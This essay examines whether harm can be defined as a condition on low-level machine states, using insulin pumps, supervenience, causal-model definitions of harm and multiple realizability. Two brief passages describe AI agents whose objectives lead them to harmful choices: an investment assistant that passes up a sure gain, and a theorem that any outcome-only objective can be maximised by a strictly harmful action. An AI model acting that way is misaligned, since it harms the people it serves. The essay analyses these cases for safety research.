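# Can harm be specified at the level of low-level computation?

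## What would it mean to specify harm at a low level?

Specifying harm means stating a condition that determines, in each case, whether something counts as harmful. People normally state such conditions in words like "injury", "loss" and "death", which describe what happens to living beings. A computer contains electrical charges that engineers treat as bits, and its processor changes those bits by rules that don't refer to anyone's welfare. So anyone who wants a machine to avoid harm faces a version of a question philosophers had already asked about value in general. Can someone write "harmful" as a condition on the machinery itself (its particles, bits, instructions or internal numbers), or must the condition always mention people, their purposes and what happens to them?

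A low-level condition would be convenient because a processor can check a condition on its own bits at every step, quickly and without judgement. Nobody knows how to build a circuit that directly checks whether someone's life has gone worse.

### Levels of description

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. For example, when a chatbot answers a medical question, the event can be described as a movement of particles, a change of bits, a run of instructions, a pattern of activations (the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input), a piece of text, or something that happens in the life of the person who asked. At each level one can write predicates, which are conditions that each state, program or event either meets or fails.

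| Level | What a description mentions | A predicate at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Positions, speeds, charges | More than a billion atoms in this region moved a centimetre in the last second |
| Bits | Contents of memory | The seventh bit at address 4096 is 1 |
| Instructions | Operations of the processor | The next instruction sends a number to the motor |
| Programs | Code and its behaviour on every input | No input makes the code command more than 25 units |
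| Activations | Numbers inside a neural network | A certain weighted sum of these numbers exceeds 3.1 |
| Text | Words and sentences | The request contains the phrase "lethal dose" |
| Events in people's lives | People, purposes, outcomes | The patient died of low blood sugar after the dose |

Specifying harm at a low level would mean finding a condition, stated in that level's terms, that every harmful case meets and no harmless case does. The low levels range from particles to neural network activations. Text is hard to classify as low or high level, because a program can match its characters one by one, but a reader takes the words to be about people.

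### Definition, detection and enforcement

People discussing low-level specifications of harm can easily confuse three different achievements, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Defining harm means stating what it is in a given vocabulary. Detecting it means using given data to tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Enforcement means imposing a rule that prevents some harm.

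An image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures, can recognise cats very reliably from a grid of pixel values, yet nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels. The trained network isn't such a definition, even though it computes a yes-or-no answer from pixels alone. If it labelled a fox as a cat, people would conclude that the network was wrong. A definition would settle whether the animal was a cat, but the network can't, because people trained it on photographs they had already sorted using the ordinary, higher-level word.

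A property can also be easy to define but impossible to detect by inspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a thought experiment in which a forger's copy of El Greco's *View of Toledo* matches the original in every microphysical detail. The copy is a forgery because El Greco did not paint it, but no one could tell the two apart by inspecting the canvas.

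Programmable drug infusion pumps routinely have software limits on the maximum dose and rate, sometimes called "guardrails", according to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a paper on automated drug delivery. To enforce such a limit, the software only has to check a number in the pump's memory. This can stop a slip of the finger from turning 5 units into 50, but it also lets through every wrong dose below the limit and blocks any larger dose, even one the patient needs. The hazard itself is defined by its effects on the patient. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* names over- and under-dosing as the main hazards of automated insulin delivery because they may cause severe low blood sugar, severe high blood sugar, or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

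### The insulin pump

An insulin pump is a small wearable device that delivers insulin under the skin through a thin tube. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so too much insulin leaves it too low and too little leaves it too high. Suppose the pump's controller executes the command "deliver 10 units" three times, with every bit in the controller the same each time. The first time, the patient's blood sugar is dangerously high, and the dose saves the patient's life. The second time, the patient has not eaten, and the dose kills the patient. The third time, a technician has put the end of the tube into a test bottle, and the dose affects no one.

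The example is simplified, but it is close to real use. According to *Insulin Pumps*, an advice page from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, the insulin a person needs changes with diet, time of day, exercise and illness. Needs also vary widely between people. The manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care warns against using its automated dosing software in patients who need less than 10 units a day, and for them the single command in the example would deliver more insulin than they need in a day. The everyday counterpart to the test bottle is filling a new tube with insulin, which users must do before wearing it. This takes 15 to 30 units, depending on the tube's length, according to the user guide reproduced in Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem t:slim X2*. Filling the tube is normal when it is detached, but the FDA tells users never to do it while the tube is attached to the body, even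 though the pump runs the same filling routine in both cases.

Philosophers of mind distinguish properties that depend on a thing alone from properties that also depend on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates this with a penny. An exact duplicate of the penny must have the same shape, but it need not be in someone's pocket, even if the original is. Similarly, the narrow state of a computer is the state of the computer alone. Its wide state also includes its surroundings, its history and the laws of nature. The surroundings include the patient, the history includes whether the patient agreed to the treatment, and the laws determine what insulin will do next.

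No predicate on the controller's narrow state, however clever, can classify every pump case correctly, because the state is the same in all of them and a predicate gives one answer per state. The answer "harmful" is wrong about the rescue and the bottle, and "harmless" is wrong about the death.

Many pumps work with glucose sensors, and a controller that also stores the sensor's readings would be better than one that doesn't. The readings enlarge the narrow state but don't turn it into the wide one, because a stored value can differ from the fact it represents. The FDA notes that pumps in general cannot detect leaks and may take time to notice a blockage, and it advises patients to check with a finger prick when their symptoms and the sensor disagree. It also tells travellers to correct the pump's clock when they cross time zones, because the programmed delivery varies over the day. A stored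 time of 3 a.m. is the same bits in Boston and in Tokyo. The controller can therefore hold exactly the same bits on two occasions when only one of them harms the patient.

A rule can still detect harm from the narrow state, but its accuracy has a calculable limit. Suppose the controller enters a given state many times, and a share *q* of those occasions ends in harm. A rule that uses only this state must classify every occasion the same way, so its error rate is *q* if it classifies them as harmless and 1 − *q* if it classifies them as harmful. The lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. If *q* is one in ten thousand, classifying every occasion as harmless is correct 99.99 per cent of the time but misses every case of harm.

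Safety engineers have drawn the same lesson from accidents. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, argues in Communications of the ACM that software cannot be unsafe in itself, because it releases only bits, and physical harm usually takes physical energy. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. Leveson's simplest example is a gun that is safe to fire in an empty desert but dangerous to fire in a crowded mall, even though the gun and the pull of the trigger are the same.

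### Supervenience

This rules out specifying harm as a predicate on the narrow state, but not as a predicate on the wide one. Whether a description is narrow or wide depends on how much of the world it covers, and whether it is low-level or high-level depends on its vocabulary. A description of the pump, the patient and the whole hospital is wide, but it could still be low-level if it referred only to particles.

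The concept of supervenience is useful for thinking about such a description. One set of properties supervenes on another when two cases cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. *Supervenience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity unless they also differ in their atoms. The arrangement of colours on an El Greco canvas supervenes on the canvas's microphysical properties, but being painted by El Greco does not, because a perfect forgery would have the same microphysical properties.

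The pump example shows that harm does not supervene on the controller's narrow state. Philosophers often argue this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defining one kind of property in terms of another implies that the first supervenes on the second. A single pair of cases that differ in the first but not the second therefore rules out every such definition, including any that nobody has proposed yet.

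The case for the wide state is much stronger. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that no other act could match this one in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, the use of the money and every later consequence, and yet be right. The same goes for harm. Someone who denied this would have to say that two deliveries of insulin could be identical particle for particle, including the patient, the past and the future, yet only one of them did harm. This holds even if harm involves a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, because the two cases would also share the laws and circumstances that determine that.

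Someone can accept this without being a materialist. Even a Cartesian dualist, who thinks minds are not physical, can hold that laws of nature tie mental differences to physical ones. Dualists and their opponents disagree about how strong the "cannot" is, but the weaker reading, impossibility under the laws of nature, is enough for machines in a world with our laws.

### From supervenience to a predicate

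The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that supervenience guarantees a matching predicate in the lower-level vocabulary. *Naturalism and Normativity*, by McNaughton, Rawling and Lovibond, sets out the argument for moral rightness, and it also applies to harm. Each possible harmful delivery of insulin has a complete low-level description (D₁, D₂, D₃, …) that covers the delivery and its world. By supervenience, any delivery that fits one of these descriptions is also harmful. Joining all the descriptions with "or" gives a single predicate D, "D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …". D applies to every harmful delivery, because each one's description is included, and only to harmful deliveries, because anything that meets D fits one of those descriptions.

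The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this construction is guaranteed to work only if low-level properties can be combined freely, using infinitely long strings of "and" and "or" and words such as "every". Each D must also include the condition that nothing else exists, because no list of particular facts entails a general fact such as "nobody else was hurt". In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) objected that Jackson's conclusion follows only from supervenience claims that are stronger and more doubtful than the one Jackson cites. For the pump, it would be enough that any two deliveries alike in every low-level respect, including their relations to everything around them, are equally harmful. This is hard to deny, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that D exists.

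The argument shows little more than that D exists, though, and D may be impossible to state in a finite number of words. Robert Brandom, in course notes on Jackson's book, observes that the number of possible worlds is presumably not finite, which is why Jackson allows that the list may need a language with infinitely long sentences. Even a finite system can have too many states to check one by one. Leveson, in Communications of the ACM, cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for a single aircraft collision-avoidance system. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 3 × 10²³ years to check them all, and the estimate covers only that one component, not the aircraft or its passengers.

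A short rule can sometimes replace a huge table, as it can for the table of even numbers, but most tables have no such rule. If a system has *N* states, there are 2ᴺ predicates on them, since each state can be in or out. There are fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁰ strings of bits shorter than *N* − 10, so fewer than one predicate in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full *N*-bit table. Supervenience alone therefore gives no reason to expect a short rule for harm, though this count does not prove that none exists, since harm is not a predicate picked at random.

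If there are infinitely many states, a counting argument also shows that some predicates cannot be computed. Every program is a finite string, so one can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such numbering covers all the predicates on an infinite set. Jackson's argument does not rule out that D is one of the predicates that no program decides. As Brandom notes, Jackson does not assume that any rule generates the items on the list, or even that a program could print them one after another.

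The existence of D also doesn't mean that anyone knows what it contains. To build the list, someone would have to sort possible deliveries into harmful and harmless, which requires already having the concept of harm. Jackson accepts that ethical language may be indispensable in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* calls a match of this kind a "gruesome entailment" and reports doubts about treating it as a principle, on the grounds that it explains nothing and no agent could use it.

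Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that the true predicate cannot be gruesome, because ordinary speakers have to be able to learn it. If they are right, and if "harmful" works like other ethical words, then some graspable pattern unites the harmful cases. That pattern may still not show up in a low-level description. McNaughton and colleagues give the example of tin openers. A child learns to pick them out by learning what they are for, but physics has no concept of purpose and so cannot group them, even though every tin opener is a physical object.

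## Is harm a property of a state, or of a comparison between outcomes?

Anyone looking for a low-level pattern common to all harmful cases has to decide whether harm is a property of a state or of a comparison. Temperature is a property of a thing's state at one moment, while lateness depends on a comparison. A train that arrives at noon is late only if it should have arrived earlier, and nobody could discover this by examining the train. If harm is like lateness, a low-level predicate for it will have to take more than the injured person's condition as input.

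Gardner's *What is Harming?* holds that a complete theory of harming has a formal component and a substantive one, which identifies what it is about people or their lives that harm interferes with. Much of the dispute over the formal component concerns comparison. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off constitutes harm, from comparative accounts, on which being worse off does. "Worse off" can mean worse off than before (the temporal version) or than one would otherwise have been (the counterfactual version).

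A non-comparative account would suit a low-level predicate best, because the predicate would only need information about one person at one time. On the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, one harms people by causing them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. But a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings surely harms the winner, who is still rich and in no bad state. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give this example in *Counterfactual harm*, a machine-learning paper that expresses the counterfactual account mathematically. They also point out that Harman's account relies on the word "causing", and that the formal methods for tracing causes themselves compare what happened with what would have happened.

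The temporal version needs two states instead of one, but both occur, so a machine could record them. It is harder to apply to people whose condition is changing anyway. A doctor who slows a fatal disease has not harmed the patient, even though the patient is worse off than a year ago. Unruh thinks the temporal version withstands its supposed counterexamples and is more plausible than the counterfactual one, but most formal work on harm starts from the counterfactual version.

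### Worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the event not occurred. It benefits a person who would have been worse off without it. This account handles both the lottery winner and the slowed disease, but it has well-known difficulties. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from the debate that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced by better-behaved notions.

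Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the theft left him no worse off. It seems to follow that Alice did not harm him, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Richens and colleagues reply that people who blame Alice are thinking of the theft's direct effect, apart from its effect on Eve. To find the direct effect, we imagine that Alice didn't steal the clubs and that Eve, as in the actual case, didn't either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

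The reply works, but someone has to decide which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues discuss two cases. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. Yet the same equations describe both cases, and only the labels on the variables differ. A predicate defined only on the equations would therefore give the same answer for both. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are two different quantities, and that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until the questioner picks one.

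Another difficulty is that the account seems to treat every failure to help as a harm. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she has merely failed to benefit him. The usual reply is to compare Alice's action with a default action, meaning what she would be expected to do. She had no obligation to give Bob anything, so the default is to give nothing. That is what she did, so she did not harm him. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so she harms him by keeping them.

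Someone has to choose the default, or baseline, and critics object that the right comparison is often unclear. Richens and colleagues blame the question rather than the definition. They argue that asking whether an act is harmful is incomplete without a stated comparison, just as it is when asking whether a treatment is effective. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, likewise analyses harm as being caused to be worse off, and includes a contrast with an alternative in the analysis. Alastair Norcross goes further and accepts only comparative statements, such as that an act is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary view that an act can harm a person without qualification.

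If Norcross is right, harmfulness is strictly a relation between an action and an alternative, not a property of the action alone. The same physical event can then be harmful relative to one alternative and harmless relative to another. Eggleston's view lets us call an action harmful without naming an alternative, but something still has to determine which alternative the action is compared with.

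### Harm in a causal model

Richens and colleagues calculate harm using a structural causal model. Such a model has variables, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others, and an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for everything the model doesn't represent explicitly, such as a patient's genes. Given values for all the noise terms, the equations determine the value of every variable.

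One can also use the model to calculate what would have happened if the action had been different. One uses the observed facts to narrow down the possible values of the noise terms, replaces the equation for the action with a different action, and recalculates the outcome. The patient's genes stay the same and only the treatment changes.

In their notation, *A* is the agent's action, *X* is the context (whatever the action cannot affect) and *Y* is the outcome. The utility *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) is a number for how good things are for the person affected, given action *a*, context *x* and outcome *y*. The default action is *ā*, and *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome that would have followed from it. The harm done by action *a*, once the outcome *y* is known, is

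h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default action might have produced. For each one, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, counts it as zero if they would have been worse off, and weights it by its probability given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the harm to expect before acting. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

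Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

The causal model has three independent noise terms. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are both resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. They would also have died untreated, so treatment 1 does no harm compared with no treatment. Patients on treatment 2 die if they are allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2, but half of the allergic patients are robust and would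 have lived untreated. With a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

In both rows, the share of patients saved minus the share killed is 30 percentage points, which is the improvement over no treatment. Recovery rates alone show this difference but not how many patients were saved and how many were killed.

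### Why a record of what happened is not enough

A clinical trial can't reveal the last column of the table, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Suppose that in a very large trial, 50 per cent of untreated patients recover and 80 per cent of treated ones do. These results are compatible with different rates of harm. If the patients who die on the treatment would all have died anyway, the harm rate is zero. If they would all have lived without it, the rate is 20 per cent. If patients' outcomes with and without treatment are statistically independent, it is 10 per cent.

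Richens and colleagues turn this into a general theorem about factual objectives, which are scores *J*(*a*, *x*, *y*) that depend only on the action taken, the context and the actual outcome. Expected utility, the rewards used in reinforcement learning and penalties learned from human feedback all have this form. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative does less expected harm and has at least as much expected utility. The theorem states that for every factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes would allow an agent to maximise the objective while choosing a strictly harmful action. The only condition is that the person's welfare depends to some extent on the outcome, for the default action and two others.

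The proof relies on what the trial leaves undetermined. If two actions have equal expected utility and equal harm, one can construct a world in which the first does slightly more harm than the second, and another in which it does slightly less, without changing the outcome statistics of any action. A factual objective gives each action the same score in both worlds, so it can't rank the two actions correctly in both. Retraining the agent doesn't help, because the new data are also the same in both worlds.

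If the counterfactual account is right, no definition of harm that uses only what actually happened can identify harm in every case. The temporal version is one such definition. Every patient who dies after either treatment has gone from ill to dead, so comparing before and after gives the same amount of harm in both groups.

This also limits predicates of a single state. Suppose a predicate's only inputs are that the patient received treatment 2 and died. Half of the patients who fit this description would have lived without the treatment and half would not, so the predicate is wrong for half of them whichever answer it gives. A predicate that also took the patient's robustness as an input could classify every death correctly, but only because whoever wrote it had used the model's equations to work out that robust patients survive untreated. If the disease mutated and began to kill robust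 patients too, the same predicate would wrongly classify their deaths as harm. So the theorem rules out a test that uses only the actual course of events and stays correct when the laws connecting actions to outcomes change. It leaves open that a complete description of the world and its laws determines whether harm occurred.

The difference can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues consider a risk-averse AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice by maximizing the expected return minus a multiple of its variance. The assistant can make a trade that is certain to add ten dollars to her return, but it never does, whatever its degree of risk aversion. It instead scales her investment up or down, or cancels it, because its objective treats losses from ordinary market swings the same as losses it causes itself. An assistant that subtracts a sufficiently large multiple of the expected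 harm from the expected return takes the ten dollars.

They also apply the definition to a published model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the baseline. The most effective dose in the model is 19.3 milligrams a day. A somewhat lower dose cuts expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. These figures come from the model, not from patients observed on both doses, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how individual responses vary.

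### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also define harm in a causal model, but replace the simple comparison with actual causation, a more elaborate test of whether one event caused another. They introduced this definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), partly because the EU's draft AI Act used "harm" and "harmful" more than 25 times and the European Commission had reported calls for a definition.

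On their test, doing *a* rather than *a′* caused outcome *o* rather than *o′* when three conditions hold. First, *a* and *o* both happened. Second, *o′* would have resulted if the agent had done *a′* while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept their actual values. Third, the cause contains no superfluous parts. An action harms a person if the actual outcome is worse than a default level of welfare, *d*, and doing that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The amount of harm is how far the actual outcome falls below *d* or the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest amount counts.

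This deals with the case of Alice and Eve without needing a special kind of harm. Eve did not steal the clubs, and we can hold that fixed, in which case Bob would have kept them if Alice had not stolen them. It also deals with the case where Alice doesn't give her golf clubs away. If Bob's default level is having no new clubs, he hasn't fallen below it.

Beckers and colleagues find that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent are those who die on treatment 1 but would have recovered on treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 20 per cent are all the patients whom treatment 2 kills, so they must include some who would have died whatever the doctor did. That fits their approach to pre-emption, since a fatal allergic reaction pre-empts the disease much as Alice pre-empts Eve.

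Both groups therefore rank treatment 2 as more harmful but disagree about the amounts of harm. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' definition uses too simple a test of causation, compares each treatment only with no treatment instead of comparing all three options at once, and takes the result of no treatment as the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the baseline is an input that the user can change. They add that a drug that works less well than another is normally described in medicine as less beneficial rather than harmful.

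They also offer counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed and imagine a rescue, the soldier lives. The officer's inaction therefore counts as an actual cause of his death. The default level must be higher than the level assigned to death, or the second sharpshooter would not count as harming the soldier either. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

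This is a serious problem for Beckers and colleagues, because it arises from the same freedom to hold variables fixed that solved the Alice and Eve case. Richens and colleagues avoid it by letting the person who asks about harm choose which causal paths to include. Their approach gives more believable answers, but it does so by leaving more of the judgement to that person.

Actual causation is also hard to compute. According to Richens and colleagues, deciding whether an action was harmful on the rival definition is at least DP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in the class DP. A problem is in DP if the answer is "yes" exactly when one puzzle has a solution and another has none, where proposed solutions to either puzzle are easy to check. The definition of an actual cause has a similar pair of conditions, since one has to find a suitable set of variables to hold fixed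 and also show that no smaller cause would do. With 30 other variables there are about a billion sets to try, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰.

A search through a finite model always ends, so this is a weaker obstacle than undecidability, where no program can answer every case. The result also covers only one definition, and only its worst case. According to Richens and colleagues, their opponents expect most causal models of harm to have only a few variables with a few values each. That may be true in a courtroom, where lawyers have already reduced the story to a handful of events, but it would not be true of the models a low-level definition would need, whose variables would be bits or particles.

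### Is a complete specification impossible?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues for a much stronger conclusion, that no specification of harm can ever be complete. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) represents the truth about harm as a random variable O and the AI's specification as a random variable I. The entropy H(O) measures uncertainty about O in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit), and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing I. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O) for any external concept that is ambiguous or depends on context, regardless of the learning algorithm or the amount of data.

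Mutual information obeys the identity I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty about O that remains once one knows I. The strict inequality I(O;I) < H(O) therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Being uncertain about O before knowing I is not enough. If O is a fair coin toss and I is an accurate record of it, H(O) and I(O;I) are both one bit, so the inequality fails.

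Young derives the strict inequality I(O;I) < H(O) from the data processing inequality and the "externality" of O. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. It shows that I(O;I) cannot exceed H(O), but it allows them to be equal, so the strict inequality depends on what "external" means. If it only means that O is a fact about the world outside the machine, the strict inequality doesn't follow, because whether a lamp is on in the next room is also an external fact, and a perfect sensor captures all of it. If it means that O contains information that I lacks, the strict inequality does follow, but only because it restates that definition in symbols. Young's theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that part of the truth about harm lies outside the specification.

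Young (2025) uses the same measures more cautiously in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, which compares the goal people intend with the goal an AI system actually has. The paper describes an ideally aligned system as one where the mutual information between the two roughly equals the entropy of the intended goal. A large gap is then a fault that some systems have and others might not.

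The inequality still holds for some specifications. A fixed rule doesn't vary from case to case, so the natural reading of I is the rule's verdict on each case. If the rule reads only the insulin pump's controller, and the three deliveries with identical bits are equally likely, its verdict carries no information about which of them does harm, while H(O) is about 0.92 bits. But if the rule could read a complete description of the world, and harm supervenes on that description, some rule's verdict would match O every time, and the information it carries about O would equal H(O). That rule may be impossible to write down or compute, but this doesn't follow from Young's inequality.

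Young also proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. But a rule that labelled every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would score a perfect 1, because anyone who knew the labels were reversed could recover the correct ones.

### What a low-level predicate would have to read

Despite their disagreements, the two groups require the same kinds of input. The first is causal structure: the equations that determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, starts from a definition close to that of Beckers and colleagues and would check it against a model of the world, so the verdict depends on the quality of that model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to the AI's own internal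 model, so the same action can count as harmful under one system's model but not under another's, even if the two models match on everything that has happened so far.

Harm also requires a baseline, which can depend on facts far from the injury. Suppose a patient with the disease in the example gets no treatment and dies. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 with a passer-by who had no duty of care. Both do nothing, and the patient's body goes through the same changes in both cases. The passer-by's default was to do nothing, so the harm is zero. The doctor's default was treatment 1, which would have saved 60 per cent of the patients who die without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.6. A predicate on particles would have to identify guidelines, employment and duties from the arrangement of matter to distinguish the two cases. The default level of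 welfare in Beckers and colleagues' account raises the same problem.

The remaining input is an assignment of welfare, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person affected. Neither definition supplies one. In the example of the two treatments, Richens and colleagues give recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0 because they assume that patients care only about survival. A computer can store those utilities, along with the equations and the baseline, and calculate the harm using only operations on bits. If someone swapped the two utilities, the computer would carry out the same operations and count the 30 per cent of patients whom treatment 1 saves as harmed by it.

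## Does it matter that harm can be realised in countless physical ways?

A low-level specification would have to work out those welfare numbers from the arrangement of particles or bits, which differs enormously from one harm to the next. An insulin overdose, a broken leg, a burglary and a false rumour can all leave someone worse off, but they have no obvious physical feature in common. Even a single kind of harm takes many forms. A thief can steal someone's savings by carrying off banknotes, forging a signature or changing a few bits in a bank's database.

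Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that many different lower-level states can bring about the same higher-level property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. Since the 1960s, many philosophers have concluded that pain cannot be defined as a physical state. If they are right, harm seems no easier to define in physical terms, since pain is one of its most common forms.

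### Pain, money and an endless "or"

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, argued against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Its defenders must name a state that occurs in every creature in pain and could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that can feel pain must all be capable of having that state. Putnam accepted that evolution might have converged on a single pain state, just as it gave octopuses and mammals eyes with nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. For example, hunger would not be a brain state if it were one chemical state in a mammal and another in an octopus. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some such case exists.

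Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state instead. A machine table lists how likely each next state and each movement is, given a creature's internal state and sensory input. On this view, any creature with the right kind of table is in pain when it receives certain inputs, whatever its body is made of. So the argument challenges chemical definitions but leaves room for a computational one. Putnam only sketched that definition. It requires something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal "damage" to the body or "dangerous" temperatures and pressures. A definition of harm that used the words "damage" or "dangerous" would be circular.

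Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics and the other sciences above physics. Gresham's law is the economic principle that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value, people spend the one that contains less precious metal and hoard the other. To reduce this law to physics in the strict sense that Fodor had in mind, one needs bridge laws, which pair each economic term with a physical one. One of them would have this form:

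x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P

Here P is a physical predicate. Some monetary exchanges involve wampum (shell beads), some dollar bills, and some a signed cheque. A physical description that covers all of them would have to be "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long list of unrelated conditions joined by "or". A law must also hold for cases that could have occurred but did not, so P would have to cover every system of money that anyone could ever invent, and the list would have no end.

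Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event, and that some physical predicate fits all the actual exchanges and nothing else. An immortal "econophysicist" might find it once history was over. But we could show that the predicate fitted only by checking every case, and we couldn't rely on it for exchanges that never took place. It also wouldn't be the kind of predicate that physics uses in its laws. Many events consist of something moving to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has laws about such events as a class. Joining two predicates that appear in laws with "or" doesn't produce another such predicate. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat, but Fodor denied that there is a law that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat.

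So Fodor's argument shows that someone who built the long predicate D from the first section by listing known cases would have no reason to trust it on new ones. It does not show that D doesn't exist. A list of poisons drawn up in 1900 would leave out tabun, the first nerve agent, which a German chemist made in 1936. Anyone who understood the list's purpose would have added tabun at once, but they could not have inferred from the chemistry of the listed substances that it belonged there.

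### Kim's reply

If pain is one state in humans and another in octopuses, we could join the two with "or" and call the result a single physical state. Putnam considered this move and thought it did not deserve to be taken seriously. Calling the combined state "wildly disjunctive" doesn't explain what is wrong with the move, and Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, objected that neither Putnam nor Fodor had given an explanation.

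Kim's own diagnosis starts from jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then learn from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have no evidence about nephrite, so they can't conclude that jade in general is green, even though their sample seemed to be excellent evidence for it. Observing some members of a class supports a conclusion about the rest only if the members are similar in the right way.

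Without this restriction, evidence would be far too easy to get. A million green emeralds are also a million green examples of "emeralds or ravens". If they confirmed that all emeralds or ravens are green, they would confirm that ravens are green. Kim did not think the word "or" was the problem, since we can describe emeralds as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds" and still generalise about them safely, because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

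Kim then turned the argument against Fodor. If pain is equivalent to a jumble of unrelated physical states, it should be just as unsuited to scientific laws as they are. Experiments might establish that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, but that would be no reason to expect the same of Martians whose brains worked on different principles. Kim concluded that psychology would split into separate theories for humans, reptiles and Martians, each of which could be reduced to the physiology of its own species through what he called a "local reduction". People would still share a concept of pain, with agreed criteria for using the word, but on this view the concept need not pick out any single property in nature.

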